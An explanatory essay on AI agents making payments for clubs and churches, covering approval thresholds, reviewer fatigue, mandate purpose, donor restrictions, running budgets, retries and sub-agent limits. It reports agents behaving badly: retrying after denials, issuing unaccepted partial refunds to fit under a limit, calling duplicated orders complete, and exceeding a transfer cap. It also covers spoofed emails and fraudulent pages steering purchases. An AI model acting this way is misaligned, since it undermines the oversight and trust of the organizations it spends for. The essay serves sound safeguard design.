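If an agent may spend up to $100 alone and the treasurer approves a $240 order of chairs, the agent's limit should still be $100 afterward. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, explains this by separating two sources of authority. The standing grant lets the agent act alone within set limits on purpose, payee and amount. A payment outside those limits needs approval from a person who has their own authority for that transaction, and the approval authorizes that one payment without changing the grant.

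Keeping approval of a payment separate from changes to the limit matters in a small organization because the person approving often has no power to change the limits. If the board set a $100 limit and the treasurer's approval of a $240 payment raised it to $240, the treasurer would be changing what the board authorized. The treasurer may also have approved the payment for a reason that won't recur, such as a wedding that weekend.

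Blackburn and colleagues also tie each approval to a hash of the exact payment, much as AP2 does with a cart. In their example, two officers approve a payment on a screen, but the file the bank receives does not match what the screen showed.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A run of approvals is a poor reason for software to stop asking. For this reason, some coding tools distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a whole session, but people often choose the broader permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A club's payment app should leave out the "don't ask again" button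 or send any request for that permission to the board.

A refusal has a similar problem. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several denials. If a treasurer declines a $180 loudspeaker, the agent may request a $165 one next, so the treasurer should tell it whether the objection was to the price or to buying a loudspeaker at all.

### How closely people look

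The best measurements of approval come from programming. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. So the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the experiment measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command.

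Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its check, and its testers had no project of their own at risk, so a treasurer guarding a congregation's money may well do better. Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the decline within a session, since the testers had equally little at stake at the start.

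*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested people from outside the software industry on more familiar errands. One group of 34 participants had to approve or block each of 18 actions in a simulated day, including seven that nobody had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of those seven, but 12 participants approved $12 of unrequested travel insurance, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. The group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

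People did worse when they had asked to be consulted. In the group that wrote standing rules, 31 of 35 chose "ask" as their rule for spending money, and 19 of those 31 then approved the insurance. The study compared whole permission systems, so it can't show why they did worse. Participants in every group reported feeling in control, so a treasurer's confidence is weak evidence that the checking works.

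Reviewers notice visible failures more easily than errors that look like success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified the problem when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure and remained highly confident. In separate interviews, users described checking less after the agent had done well for a while. Most bad purchases would also show no visible failure, because a request for the wrong toner cartridge looks like any other toner request.

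Approvers often don't have enough information to make a good decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. A $48 charge for printer paper is reasonable unless the club bought the same paper last week. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tested agents on payment tasks, repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of 141 recorded scam events. A person who saw only the shop, the amount and the agent's explanation would have trouble catching either.

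People who get too many prompts may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent proceed without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more encouraging finding by Anthropic, that experienced users both approve automatically and interrupt their agents more often. For payments, interrupting helps only if somebody is watching while the agent shops.

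Asking about everything might even be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first C requests and then tires. After ℓ requests, the chance of a correct decision is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer everything, compared with 42% when it sent about two-thirds. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible. Both percentages are high partly because he deliberately chose hard cases.

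### Sixty requests a month

If a volunteer treasurer's agent makes 60 requests a month, reviewing each for two minutes takes two hours a month, or 24 hours a year. Two minutes is enough to open the shop's page, compare the price and look for an earlier order. If the treasurer spent eight seconds on each request, as participants in the simulated day did, they would finish all 60 in eight minutes and check almost nothing.

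Now suppose only purchases above $100 need approval, and there are eight of these a month. At two minutes each, approving them takes 16 minutes. If the eight average $300 and the other 52 average $25, the treasurer still sees $2,400 of the $3,700, or about 65%, before it leaves the account.

The other 52 payments need their own cap. An agent could spend just under $100 on each, or almost $5,200 in total, without asking anyone. A budget of $1,500 a month for purchases made without approval would cover the usual $1,300 with $200 to spare.

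The treasurer could then use some of the saved time for better checks. Five minutes on each of the eight large requests would take 40 minutes, and 20 seconds on each of the 52 small ones, read from the bank's record at the end of the month, would take about 17. Looking at every payment would still take less than an hour in total.

The timing of the requests also matters. Two a day would probably not tire the treasurer, though they might start tapping "approve" out of habit. If the treasurer saved all 60 for Sunday evening, the last ten would come after the first 50 prompts, the point beyond which Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty.

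But those testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they got tired, so a shorter queue is not enough. Each request should include the shop's list price, the fund to charge and any recent order for the same item. Ordinary software can look up the earlier receipts and display a warning, so that the approver can see an error that would otherwise be hidden.

An amount threshold would also miss the $40 of hallway paint charged to the organ fund. Blackburn and colleagues would require approval for a new payee, a changed destination or a payment method that cannot be reversed, whatever the amount. A small organization should also require it for any spending from a restricted fund, unless the board has already approved that purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) likewise concludes that whether an agent should buy without asking depends on its warrant to do so and on the purchase's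 reversibility, price and urgency. In its tests, a simple check for warrant reduced unwarranted purchases with far fewer interruptions than confirming every purchase. Each extra trigger adds review time, however, and if the eight requests became 25, spending five minutes on each would again take more than two hours.

The treasurer might do better to review a month's shopping list in advance than to approve each payment. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans over taste, and Anthropic did not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Still, people seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single request. A PTA that votes to release funds for the summer already approves spending in advance.

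### An agent as the second approver

A club with one active officer might want an agent to give the second approval. The idea has some merit on accuracy alone, since Anthropic's automated check stopped 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. An agent could also compare every invoice with past orders at any hour, without the mistakes people make when they are bored.

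An agent should not count as one of the two people who approve a payment. Dual approval relies on two people who can each refuse and who each answer to the members. Blackburn and colleagues treat an agent as having only the authority a principal has granted it. If the treasurer grants that authority, approval by both the treasurer and the agent amounts to one officer approving twice. A second agent from another company would be more independent, but both agents could accept the same false invoice. A club with only one available officer should record one human approval and one automated check, and find a second person for large payments.

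Removing a person's approval takes away more protection when the same agent prepares, makes and reconciles payments. For example, the agent might mistake a reminder from the bus company for a new bill, pay the $450 a second time and file the reminder as the supporting document. When it reconciled the accounts at the end of the month, it would find a document for each payment and report that everything matched, so the same mistake would cause the overpayment and hide it. A treasurer reading the bank statement would see two payments of $450 and remember only one trip.

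AAFCPAs, an accounting firm that also sells advice on AI, published guidance on AI agents after an April 2026 seminar for more than 530 nonprofit finance leaders. The firm advises finance teams to define what an agent can approve, where it can read or write data, and when a person must review. It describes these boundaries as extensions of the segregation-of-duties policies that most nonprofits already have. It says an agent should stop and ask when a case is unclear or exceeds a threshold, and should record the data it used, the actions it took and the rules it applied. The firm suggests starting with low-risk processes that the staff understand well.

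AAFCPAs does not ask for a person to approve every payment, and it lets each organization set its own dollar thresholds. It also recommends using agents for whole workflows, from invoice intake through approval to data entry, because it assumes that an agent carries out decisions "exactly as instructed." A small nonprofit that follows this advice should still have a person do the bank reconciliation, which takes an hour a month for most clubs.

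## The case for an agent that acts on the purpose of its mandate

Even an agent that followed every instruction exactly would sometimes buy the wrong thing, because nobody writes complete instructions. A treasurer who lets an agent spend up to $200 on food for the youth picnic probably won't add that the food has to arrive before the picnic, or that two of the children can't eat nuts. A volunteer would work this out from knowing what the money was for. Some people argue that an agent should do the same and act on the purpose of its mandate, which is what the organization wanted the spending to achieve. The agent can't work out which food to buy from a card limit alone, and a treasurer who has to explain every detail saves little work by delegating the purchase.

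### What the law asks of human agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The Restatement summarizes US common law, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute. Software cannot agree in this sense, so the legal agent is the treasurer or youth director who uses the AI. The rules are still a useful standard for AI agents because they deal with the same problem of incomplete instructions.

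Section 2.02, quoted in an Open Casebook teaching text, gives an agent authority to do what the principal asked for or implied, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives," as the agent reasonably understands them. A mechanic asked to repair a customer's brakes can use a half-inch socket without separate permission, but the request does not authorize the mechanic to open a laboratory and develop new brakes.

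Incidental authority can extend further than a principal expects. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners. The court held the homeowners to the terms the manufacturer had printed on the packaging, even though only the roofers had seen them. A club that uses an AI agent to make purchases should expect the agent to accept terms that no member has read.

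The agent's understanding has to be reasonable at the time of acting, so authority can shrink without anyone changing the mandate. If the pastor cancels the picnic on Tuesday and the youth director hears about it, the director can't reasonably order the buns on Wednesday, even though the $200 mandate is still on file.

Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to stay within their authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A buyer therefore can't ignore a limit just because a larger purchase would serve the principal better, but still has to work out what the limit means. A bill of $212 could fall within a limit of "about $200" but would exceed one of "no more than $200, including tax."

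### Why every mandate has gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compare instructions for AI systems to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. The parties fail to foresee some events, find others too expensive to write down, and may leave out terms that a court couldn't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who specify goals for AI systems leave gaps for similar reasons.

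Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Its designers did not think about a vase in its path, so the reward does not discourage the robot from knocking the vase over. A human worker with the same job would walk around it, because law and custom fill in what the employment contract leaves out. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply such norms.

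This is a theoretical argument about AI systems in general, but it applies well to shopping. Ten yes-or-no facts about a purchase, such as whether the shop accepts returns or whether the food contains nuts, can combine in 1,024 ways, and no treasurer will write a rule for each one.

The argument gives less support for exceeding a spending limit. Courts add implied terms where a contract is silent, but they ordinarily won't add one that contradicts an express term. The treasurer's mandate doesn't mention nuts, but it does give a figure for the price.

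### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also wants them to remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

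*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and quotes a passage warning against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. "The board would obviously approve another $12" is such a prediction, even if it is correct.

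KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The payment is meant to reach the supplier, so an agent that considers its purpose has a reason to check. OpenAI's Model Spec also bars the model from letting an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If an agent notices that the treasurer likes one bakery but the payee list names another, it still has to use the one on the list.

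The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* dealt with money more directly. It required the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggested recording this in a form with fields for the maximum cost and the latest time, much like a spending mandate. The agent had to keep to the agreed scope even if going beyond it seemed to serve the user's interest. If it could not finish the task within that scope, it had to ask for a wider one. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London without giving a budget, and the model proposes a $4,000 total and waits for an answer before booking.

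Mowshowitz judged the two editions similar overall, but noted that OpenAI had turned the section on controlling side effects, which in 2025 included direct spending, into a default that users can explicitly override. A treasurer who tells an agent to ignore side effects may therefore also be removing a precaution against unwanted spending.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), relies more on character and judgment than on rules, but it still asks Claude models to stay within what people have asked and authorized them to do. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to the goals behind them. It also warns that a model that meets an obstacle in a long task may lean towards concluding that a boundary doesn't apply, because that would let it finish. Claude may instead report that it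 can't see a way to do the task as specified. A shopping agent, for example, would tell the treasurer that it could not book the park's pavilion for $200.

Both companies therefore want their models to use purpose to fill gaps, and neither treats it as permission to exceed a stated budget. But their documents describe only intended behavior, so a treasurer should still set a limit on the card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI measured 87% overall compliance for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model.

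### Gift cards, sandwiches and a $212 pavilion

Suppose the treasurer's mandate lets the agent spend up to $200, including tax, on "supplies and bookings" for a youth picnic on Saturday, June 12. The agent may pay the local supermarket and the parks department. Whether it should act on the mandate's purpose depends on how it would use that purpose.

Suppose a church has authorized an agent to buy picnic supplies at a supermarket, and an email that seems to come from the pastor asks it to buy $150 of gift cards. The supermarket sells them, the amount is within the limit, and "supplies" is vague enough to include them, so an agent that looked only at the wording would buy them. But swindlers who pose as clergy often ask for gift cards because they can spend the codes right away. An agent that considered the purpose of its mandate would question why a picnic needed gift cards and ask the treasurer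 before paying. It should not refuse outright, because the cards might be prizes for the sack race.

Purpose can also help the agent choose among purchases that the mandate clearly allows. The supermarket offers a tray of sandwiches for $120 with delivery on Monday, June 14, and a similar one for $145 with delivery on the morning of the picnic. Both satisfy every written limit, but the cheaper tray would be useless because it would arrive on the wrong day. The agent should order the $145 tray and record why. Relying on the agent's judgment is reasonable here because a bad choice can lose the organization no more than it had already authorized the agent to spend.

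The agent might also use the purpose of its mandate to justify exceeding the written limit. Suppose the limit is $200 and its supermarket cart comes to $196 before tax and about $212 after. The agent could argue that the treasurer cares more about feeding the children than about $12. But leaving out $12 of paper tablecloths would bring the total down to about $199 without reducing the food. An agent that is free to stretch its limit has less reason to look for such a solution.

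Sometimes there is nothing to leave out. If the parks department has raised the fee for its only pavilion to $212, the agent must either pay it or lose the booking. Nearly every member of the congregation would want it to pay. The board could also ratify the payment afterward, as a PTA's members do for their executive board. But the decision to ratify belongs to the people voting, and an agent that pays first is only guessing how they will vote.

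### Letting purpose narrow the mandate but not widen it

These cases suggest that an agent may use the purpose of its mandate to turn down a purchase or ask a question, but not to spend more than the wording allows, pay someone else, or buy something the wording excludes.

The agent may buy something without asking only if the wording of its mandate allows the purchase and the agent believes the purchase will serve the mandate's purpose.

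| Purchase | Within the wording? | Seems to serve the picnic? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $145 of sandwiches, delivered on June 12 | Yes | Yes | Buys them |
| $150 of gift cards | Arguably | Doubtful | Asks before buying |
| Pavilion for $212 | No | Yes | Asks, and does not pay without new authority |
| $300 loudspeaker for the office | No | No | Does not buy it |

An agent limited to W ∩ P has no authority to buy anything outside W, however badly it judges the purpose. If a fraudulent web page convinces it that the picnic needs $5,000 of fireworks, the agent will wrongly place them in P, but they are still outside W, so it has no authority to buy them. An agent that could buy anything in P would have no such limit. The rule works well with a card limit, because ordinary software can enforce the amount in W while the model checks whether each purchase serves the purpose. It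 is also compatible with AP2's principle that payments need verifiable intent, because the agent's inferences can stop a payment but can't authorize one.

The rule causes problems in everyday shopping. If the mandate doesn't say whether $200 includes tax, the agent has to assume that it does or ask. If the treasurer listed one brand of paper plates and the shop has run out, the agent can't switch to another brand at the same price, even though nobody would object. Treasurers can avoid most of these problems by adding a few words, such as "or the nearest equivalent" or "plus up to 10% for tax and delivery." With that allowance for tax, the treasurer would have authorized the $212 cart in advance.

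Narrowing a mandate can also cause harm. An agent that pays the monthly premium on the building's insurance might notice that the hall is closed for August and conclude that the payment serves no purpose. If it holds the payment back, the policy could lapse. When the organization already owes the money and the mandate's wording covers the payment, an agent with a vague doubt about purpose should ask well before the due date and pay on time if nobody answers. If the account number has changed, however, the agent should hold the payment until someone has confirmed the details.

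An agent could also use purpose as an excuse to impose its own preferences. It might decide that a health-conscious congregation wouldn't really want doughnuts after the service. OpenAI's warning about privately deciding what people want applies here too, although no money is at risk. The agent may mention its concern once, but if the treasurer still wants doughnuts, it should buy them.

People need to be able to see what an agent has decided not to buy. Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) offers a theory of assistants that act under a standing mandate their principal can revoke. He argues that such an assistant has to decide whether to act, ask, monitor, defer or refrain, and that it should leave a trace when it refrains. The paper has no experiments, but the suggestion is practical. If the agent skips the gift cards without telling anyone, the treasurer may never learn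 that someone is impersonating the pastor.

### A burst pipe at two in the morning

Emergencies provide the best argument against the rule. Suppose a congregation lets its agent hire contractors for up to $300 a job. At two in the morning, a sensor in the church hall reports a leak, and the only available plumber charges $450. The agent calls the treasurer, the pastor and two trustees, but nobody answers. If the water runs until breakfast, it will do $8,000 of damage.

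Even if the chance of a real leak is only 10%, the expected damage is $800, well above the plumber's fee. A human caretaker with the church's card would probably pay, and the board would probably thank them. An agent that let the hall flood over a $150 difference would seem to have misunderstood why it was given authority over repairs.

The law is fairly favorable to the caretaker. Section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, the 1958 predecessor of the current one, covers unforeseen situations that the agent's authority makes no provision for. An agent who can't practicably reach the principal may do what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent a substantial loss. A court might well accept that the board was thinking of dripping taps when it chose the $300 limit, though one could object that the limit is a provision and that the board meant it to cover all repairs. The asymmetric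 rule is stricter than the law's treatment of people.

There are good reasons to be stricter with software. The caretaker can walk into the hall and see the water, while the agent has only a sensor reading or a message that somebody else may have sent. Fraudsters routinely invent emergencies, often when the person in charge is away. If agents could exceed their limits whenever a matter was urgent and nobody answered, a thief would only have to send an urgent invoice while the treasurer was on a plane. The exception would also be hard to limit, because the reasoning that justifies spending $450 to prevent $8,000 of damage would also justify spending $4,500.

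Boards can also plan for emergencies without predicting each one. This congregation could authorize its agent to spend up to $1,000 per incident with any of three named plumbers, but only to stop damage in progress and only after calling four people in turn. The congregation could keep the money on a separate card. The agent could then pay the $450 within its mandate, and the board would have considered the spending limit at a meeting before the emergency.

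Without such a clause, the agent could still ask the plumber to shut off the water for $300 and leave the repair until morning, or call a neighbor who has a key. If anyone were in danger, it could alert emergency services without spending anything.

These options won't always be enough. Some boards will forget to write an emergency clause, and a few of them will end up with a flooded hall that an agent allowed to exceed its limit would have saved. Supporters of the rule have to accept such losses. For most small organizations the rule is probably still worth keeping, because the board can add a missing clause at its next meeting, and if the agent could overrule its own limit, the board wouldn't know how much it could lose.

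### When the board, the treasurer and the donor disagree

An agent that acts on the purpose of its mandate also needs to know whose purpose to follow. The youth director may want a memorable picnic and the treasurer a cheap one, while the board mainly hopes to attract new families. Ferreira distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns the agent a task. The youth director may give the agent its shopping list, but only as a delegator, since the principal is the congregation.

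The organization's rules determine who can speak for the agent's principal. In a PTA, the members do, so the agent should follow the purpose recorded in their minutes. An officer can narrow that purpose, for example by asking for a picnic without fireworks, but can't widen it to include a staff dinner. An individual member who emails the agent a suggestion has no authority over the agent, even if the suggestion is excellent. Whoever writes the mandate should state in a sentence what the spending is for, because an agent that has to guess will probably give too much weight to the last person who talked to it.

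The software's setup can make this problem worse. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model gives more weight to instructions from the developer who built an application than to those from the person using it. Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 edition describes the same ranking. The 2025 Spec also has the model follow the later of two conflicting instructions at the same level. If the treasurer pastes the board's mandate into an ordinary chat, and the youth director later types "forget the limit, get the bigger one" there, the model may treat the director's message as a valid update. The board can guard against this by having someone put the mandate in the application's settings, where users can't replace it. Emails and invoices that the agent reads have no authority under the 2025 Spec unless someone with authority has granted it.

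A donor's restriction comes before all of these people's wishes, even those of a unanimous board.

### How a donor's restriction changes

An organization can change a restriction, but the law makes it involve someone else. Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (2006), a model law on charitable funds. It offers several ways to change what a fund is for:

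- The donor can agree in writing to release or change the restriction, as long as the organization still uses the money for one of its charitable purposes.
- A court can change the purpose if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The new use must be consistent with the charitable purposes in the original gift document, and the state's attorney general must have a chance to be heard.
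- The organization can make the change itself, on the same grounds, if the fund is small and old. The model law sets the thresholds at less than $25,000 and more than 20 years. The organization must notify the attorney general and wait 60 days. Some states use other figures.

In Ireland, the Charities Regulator can approve a cy-près scheme, which moves charitable funds to a purpose close to the original one.

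Suppose a church has sold its organ and still has $900 in the organ fund. An agent looking for a way to pay for hallway paint might reason that the donor loved the church's music, that concertgoers use the hallway, and that the money is helping no one in the fund. All of this could be true, but the board itself could not take the money for those reasons, even after a vote, so it can't give an agent the power to do so.

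Interpreting a restriction is different from changing it. Trustees often have to decide what a donor's words cover, such as whether a table tennis table helps young people "grow in faith." They can reasonably decide either way if they act in good faith and record the reason. An agent can apply a decision the trustees have already recorded. If they haven't made one, the agent should ask them before it buys the table.

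For the $900, the agent can look up the gift letter, check whether the donor is still alive and draft a request for written consent. The money stays in the organ fund until the donor replies or the board obtains a change in one of the other ways.

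## Whether limits hold when purchases are split, repeated or passed on

An agent can stay within its limit on every payment and still spend more than the board intended. Suppose a club lets its agent spend up to $100 per purchase without approval, and needs $240 worth of folding chairs. The agent could place three orders of $80 each, all within the limit. If the shop's website froze during the third order, the agent might place it again. It could also keep each payment within the limit by buying from several shops, or by passing parts of the job to other agents that each have their own $100 limit.

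*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes a general weakness in authorization rules that check each transaction separately and miss cumulative spending. A series of valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Several agents can also divide the payments so that each agent stays within its own rules. The survey somewhat overstates the gap, since it also lists wallets whose rules include cumulative limits. The problem also exists outside blockchains, for example with a card that has only a per-transaction limit.

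### Keeping a running total

The usual remedy is a running total. Before each payment, software adds the new amount to everything the agent has already spent and compares the sum with the budget:

amount already spent + new payment ≤ budget

If the budget is $1,000 and the agent has spent $940, a $75 order would bring the total to $1,015, so the software rejects it. A $60 order would bring the total to exactly $1,000 and go through. A card's monthly limit and AP2's budget constraint both work this way.

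*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, states that accepted payments can't add up to more than the budget if software checks every payment before it settles and no payment has a negative cost. *Concordat* (2026) describes released software that broke the second condition. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts when one agent passed part of its allowance to another, so an agent with $500 could hand over minus $100 and end up with $600. The next version fixed this. Spending-limit software should also add an $80 refund back to the budget only when the money from the shop reaches the account.

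The treasurer also has to decide when the total resets. With a limit of $1,000 per calendar month, an agent could spend $1,000 on June 30 and another $1,000 on July 1. A limit on spending over any 30-day period would prevent this, but it is harder to check against a monthly bank statement.

A running total doesn't stop an agent from splitting an order to avoid approval. If the budget has $700 left, three $80 orders for chairs pass both the running total and the $100 approval threshold. OWASP's spending policy deals with this by combining related transactions, but somebody has to judge which ones are related. Software could instead add up everything the agent buys from one shop within seven days, but an agent that bought the chairs from three shops would get past this cruder rule.

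Agents sometimes shrink a payment to fit a limit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which customer-service agents were asked for a refund above their $500 limit and should have referred the request to someone else. The software let no refund above $500 through, but in nine of 60 trials the agent issued a partial refund within the limit, though the customer had not accepted one.

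### Two requests at once

A running total can also fail when two agents share a budget and ask to pay at nearly the same moment:

1. The agents have spent $940 of their $1,000.
2. One agent asks to pay $45 for juice. The software calculates a total of $985 and approves.
3. Before the software records that payment, the other agent asks to pay $50 for paper. The recorded total is still $940, so the software calculates $990 and approves.
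4. Both payments go through, and the agents have spent $1,035.

To prevent this, the software has to reserve the $45 in the same step as the check. The request for $50 would then bring the total to $1,035, so the software would refuse it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the most an action could cost. An agent that only looks up its remaining budget before shopping has made a preliminary check.

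Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested agents that shared a budget for AI model fees. When the agents could use the budget simultaneously without any safeguard, they overspent in all 30 trials. Khan also tried three safer versions, including one with a simple lock on the budget, and none overspent in 30 trials. His default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, because nobody knows in advance how much text a model will produce. Reserving the right amount is easier for shopping, where the agent usually knows the price with tax and delivery before it pays.

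The check also has to happen at the time of payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorizes its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

### When the shop doesn't answer

If an order times out, the agent doesn't know whether the shop received it. Ordering again might buy the chairs twice, and giving up might leave the club without any.

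Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied how agents handle requests that get no reply, using 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The tasks included billing customers, sending emails and opening support tickets. When the first request had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the leading models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a treasurer shouldn't rely on the agent to mention a double order.

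Better checking can't fully solve this. Li proves it by comparing two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the shop never received the order, and in the other, the order will arrive after the agent has stopped waiting. An agent that always reorders in the first situation will also reorder in the second, and buy twice. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish it.

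A more reliable solution is an idempotency key, a unique code that the buyer's software attaches to an order. If the same code arrives twice, the shop processes the order only once. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

Having ordinary software attach the key is safer than leaving it to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key along with an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Alternative key string," but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key." Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

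Many shops won't offer keys, and then the agent should ask a person. In Li's experiment, the leading models made fewer duplicates when they couldn't check (13%) than when they could (about 30%), because without a check they usually asked the human operator.

A timeout can also make the running total wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain how in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose two agents each have $100 from a $200 budget. One spends its $100. The other sends a $100 payment and gets no reply in time, so the software assumes the payment failed and returns the money to the budget. The first agent spends that $100 too, and then the missing payment goes through. The agents have now spent $300, even though the software divided the budget correctly.

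Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened, and the passage of time doesn't count. If nobody can ever find out, the software permanently retires that part of the budget. This could be a nuisance for a large automated system, but a club's treasurer can usually settle the question by calling the shop.

### A separate cap for each payee

Some mandates set a cap for each shop. If a club allows its agent $150 a month at each of 12 shops, the agent can spend $1,800 a month, even if the board intended about $600. Each new shop on the payee list raises the total by $150. An overall ceiling of $600 a month limits the agent to that amount however many shops are on the list.

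*AESP* (Wang, 2026) presents the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The protocol approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so the most permissive matching policy decides the outcome. Wang makes the owner responsible for avoiding overly broad policies. The protocol also keeps a separate budget for each currency, so an owner who sets limits in two currencies has authorized the sum of both.

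### Passing a budget to sub-agents

An agent can pass part of its task and authority to another agent, called a sub-agent. For example, a church's treasurer might give an agent $1,000 for a youth retreat, and the agent might assign the catering to one sub-agent and the transport to another.

An agent should not pass on more authority than it has. If the lead agent may pay four companies, the catering agent may pay some or all of those four but not a fifth, and it can't have a higher limit than the lead agent. This rule alone does not protect the budget. Both sub-agents could have the same $1,000 limit as the lead agent, and if each agent's spending were counted separately, the three could spend $3,000.

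The software therefore also has to reserve each sub-agent's limit from the money the lead agent has left. If the lead agent has already spent $300, it has $700 to pass on. It could give $400 to the catering agent and $250 to the transport agent, and keep $50. It could not then create another sub-agent with a limit of $100.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10% to 15% of a budget for unexpected costs before dividing the rest, and returning unused money to a shared pool as agents finish. The lead agent should take money back only when it knows the outcome of all the sub-agent's payments, or it could repeat the mistake that Zhu and Wang describe.

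AESP follows both rules. The human owner has to sign a sub-agent's certificate and policy before the sub-agent can exist. The software reserves the sub-agent's limits from its parent's remaining budget and debits the parent for whatever the sub-agent spends, so all the agents together can't exceed the top agent's limits. The debits have to come out of the reserved amount, or the software would count the same money twice. If a sub-agent requests a payment outside its policy, the request goes to the owner, because a parent agent can't approve it. All of this assumes that agents can't sign payments without going through AESP's checks.

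*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which an agent carries a signed token that records who authorized it and what it may do. Each agent in a chain can add restrictions but can't remove any. The token has a budget field, which sets a ceiling for that token but doesn't keep a running balance. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a $5.00 budget gives another agent a limit of $0.50. The first agent could give the same limit to 20 agents, for a total of $10, and every token would be valid. An agent with a $0.50 limit could also spend that amount several times.

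Prakash acknowledges this and leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. AIP can help a merchant see who authorized an agent, but a treasurer would need something else to track the total.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a delegation budget with six ceilings. They cover the length of the delegation chain, the cumulative damage agents could do, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of data, the mixing of domains, and computing costs. None caps the money spent on purchases, although the ceiling on irreversible actions can limit the number of payments. In one test, an agent limited to two transfers attempted three, and the software blocked it.

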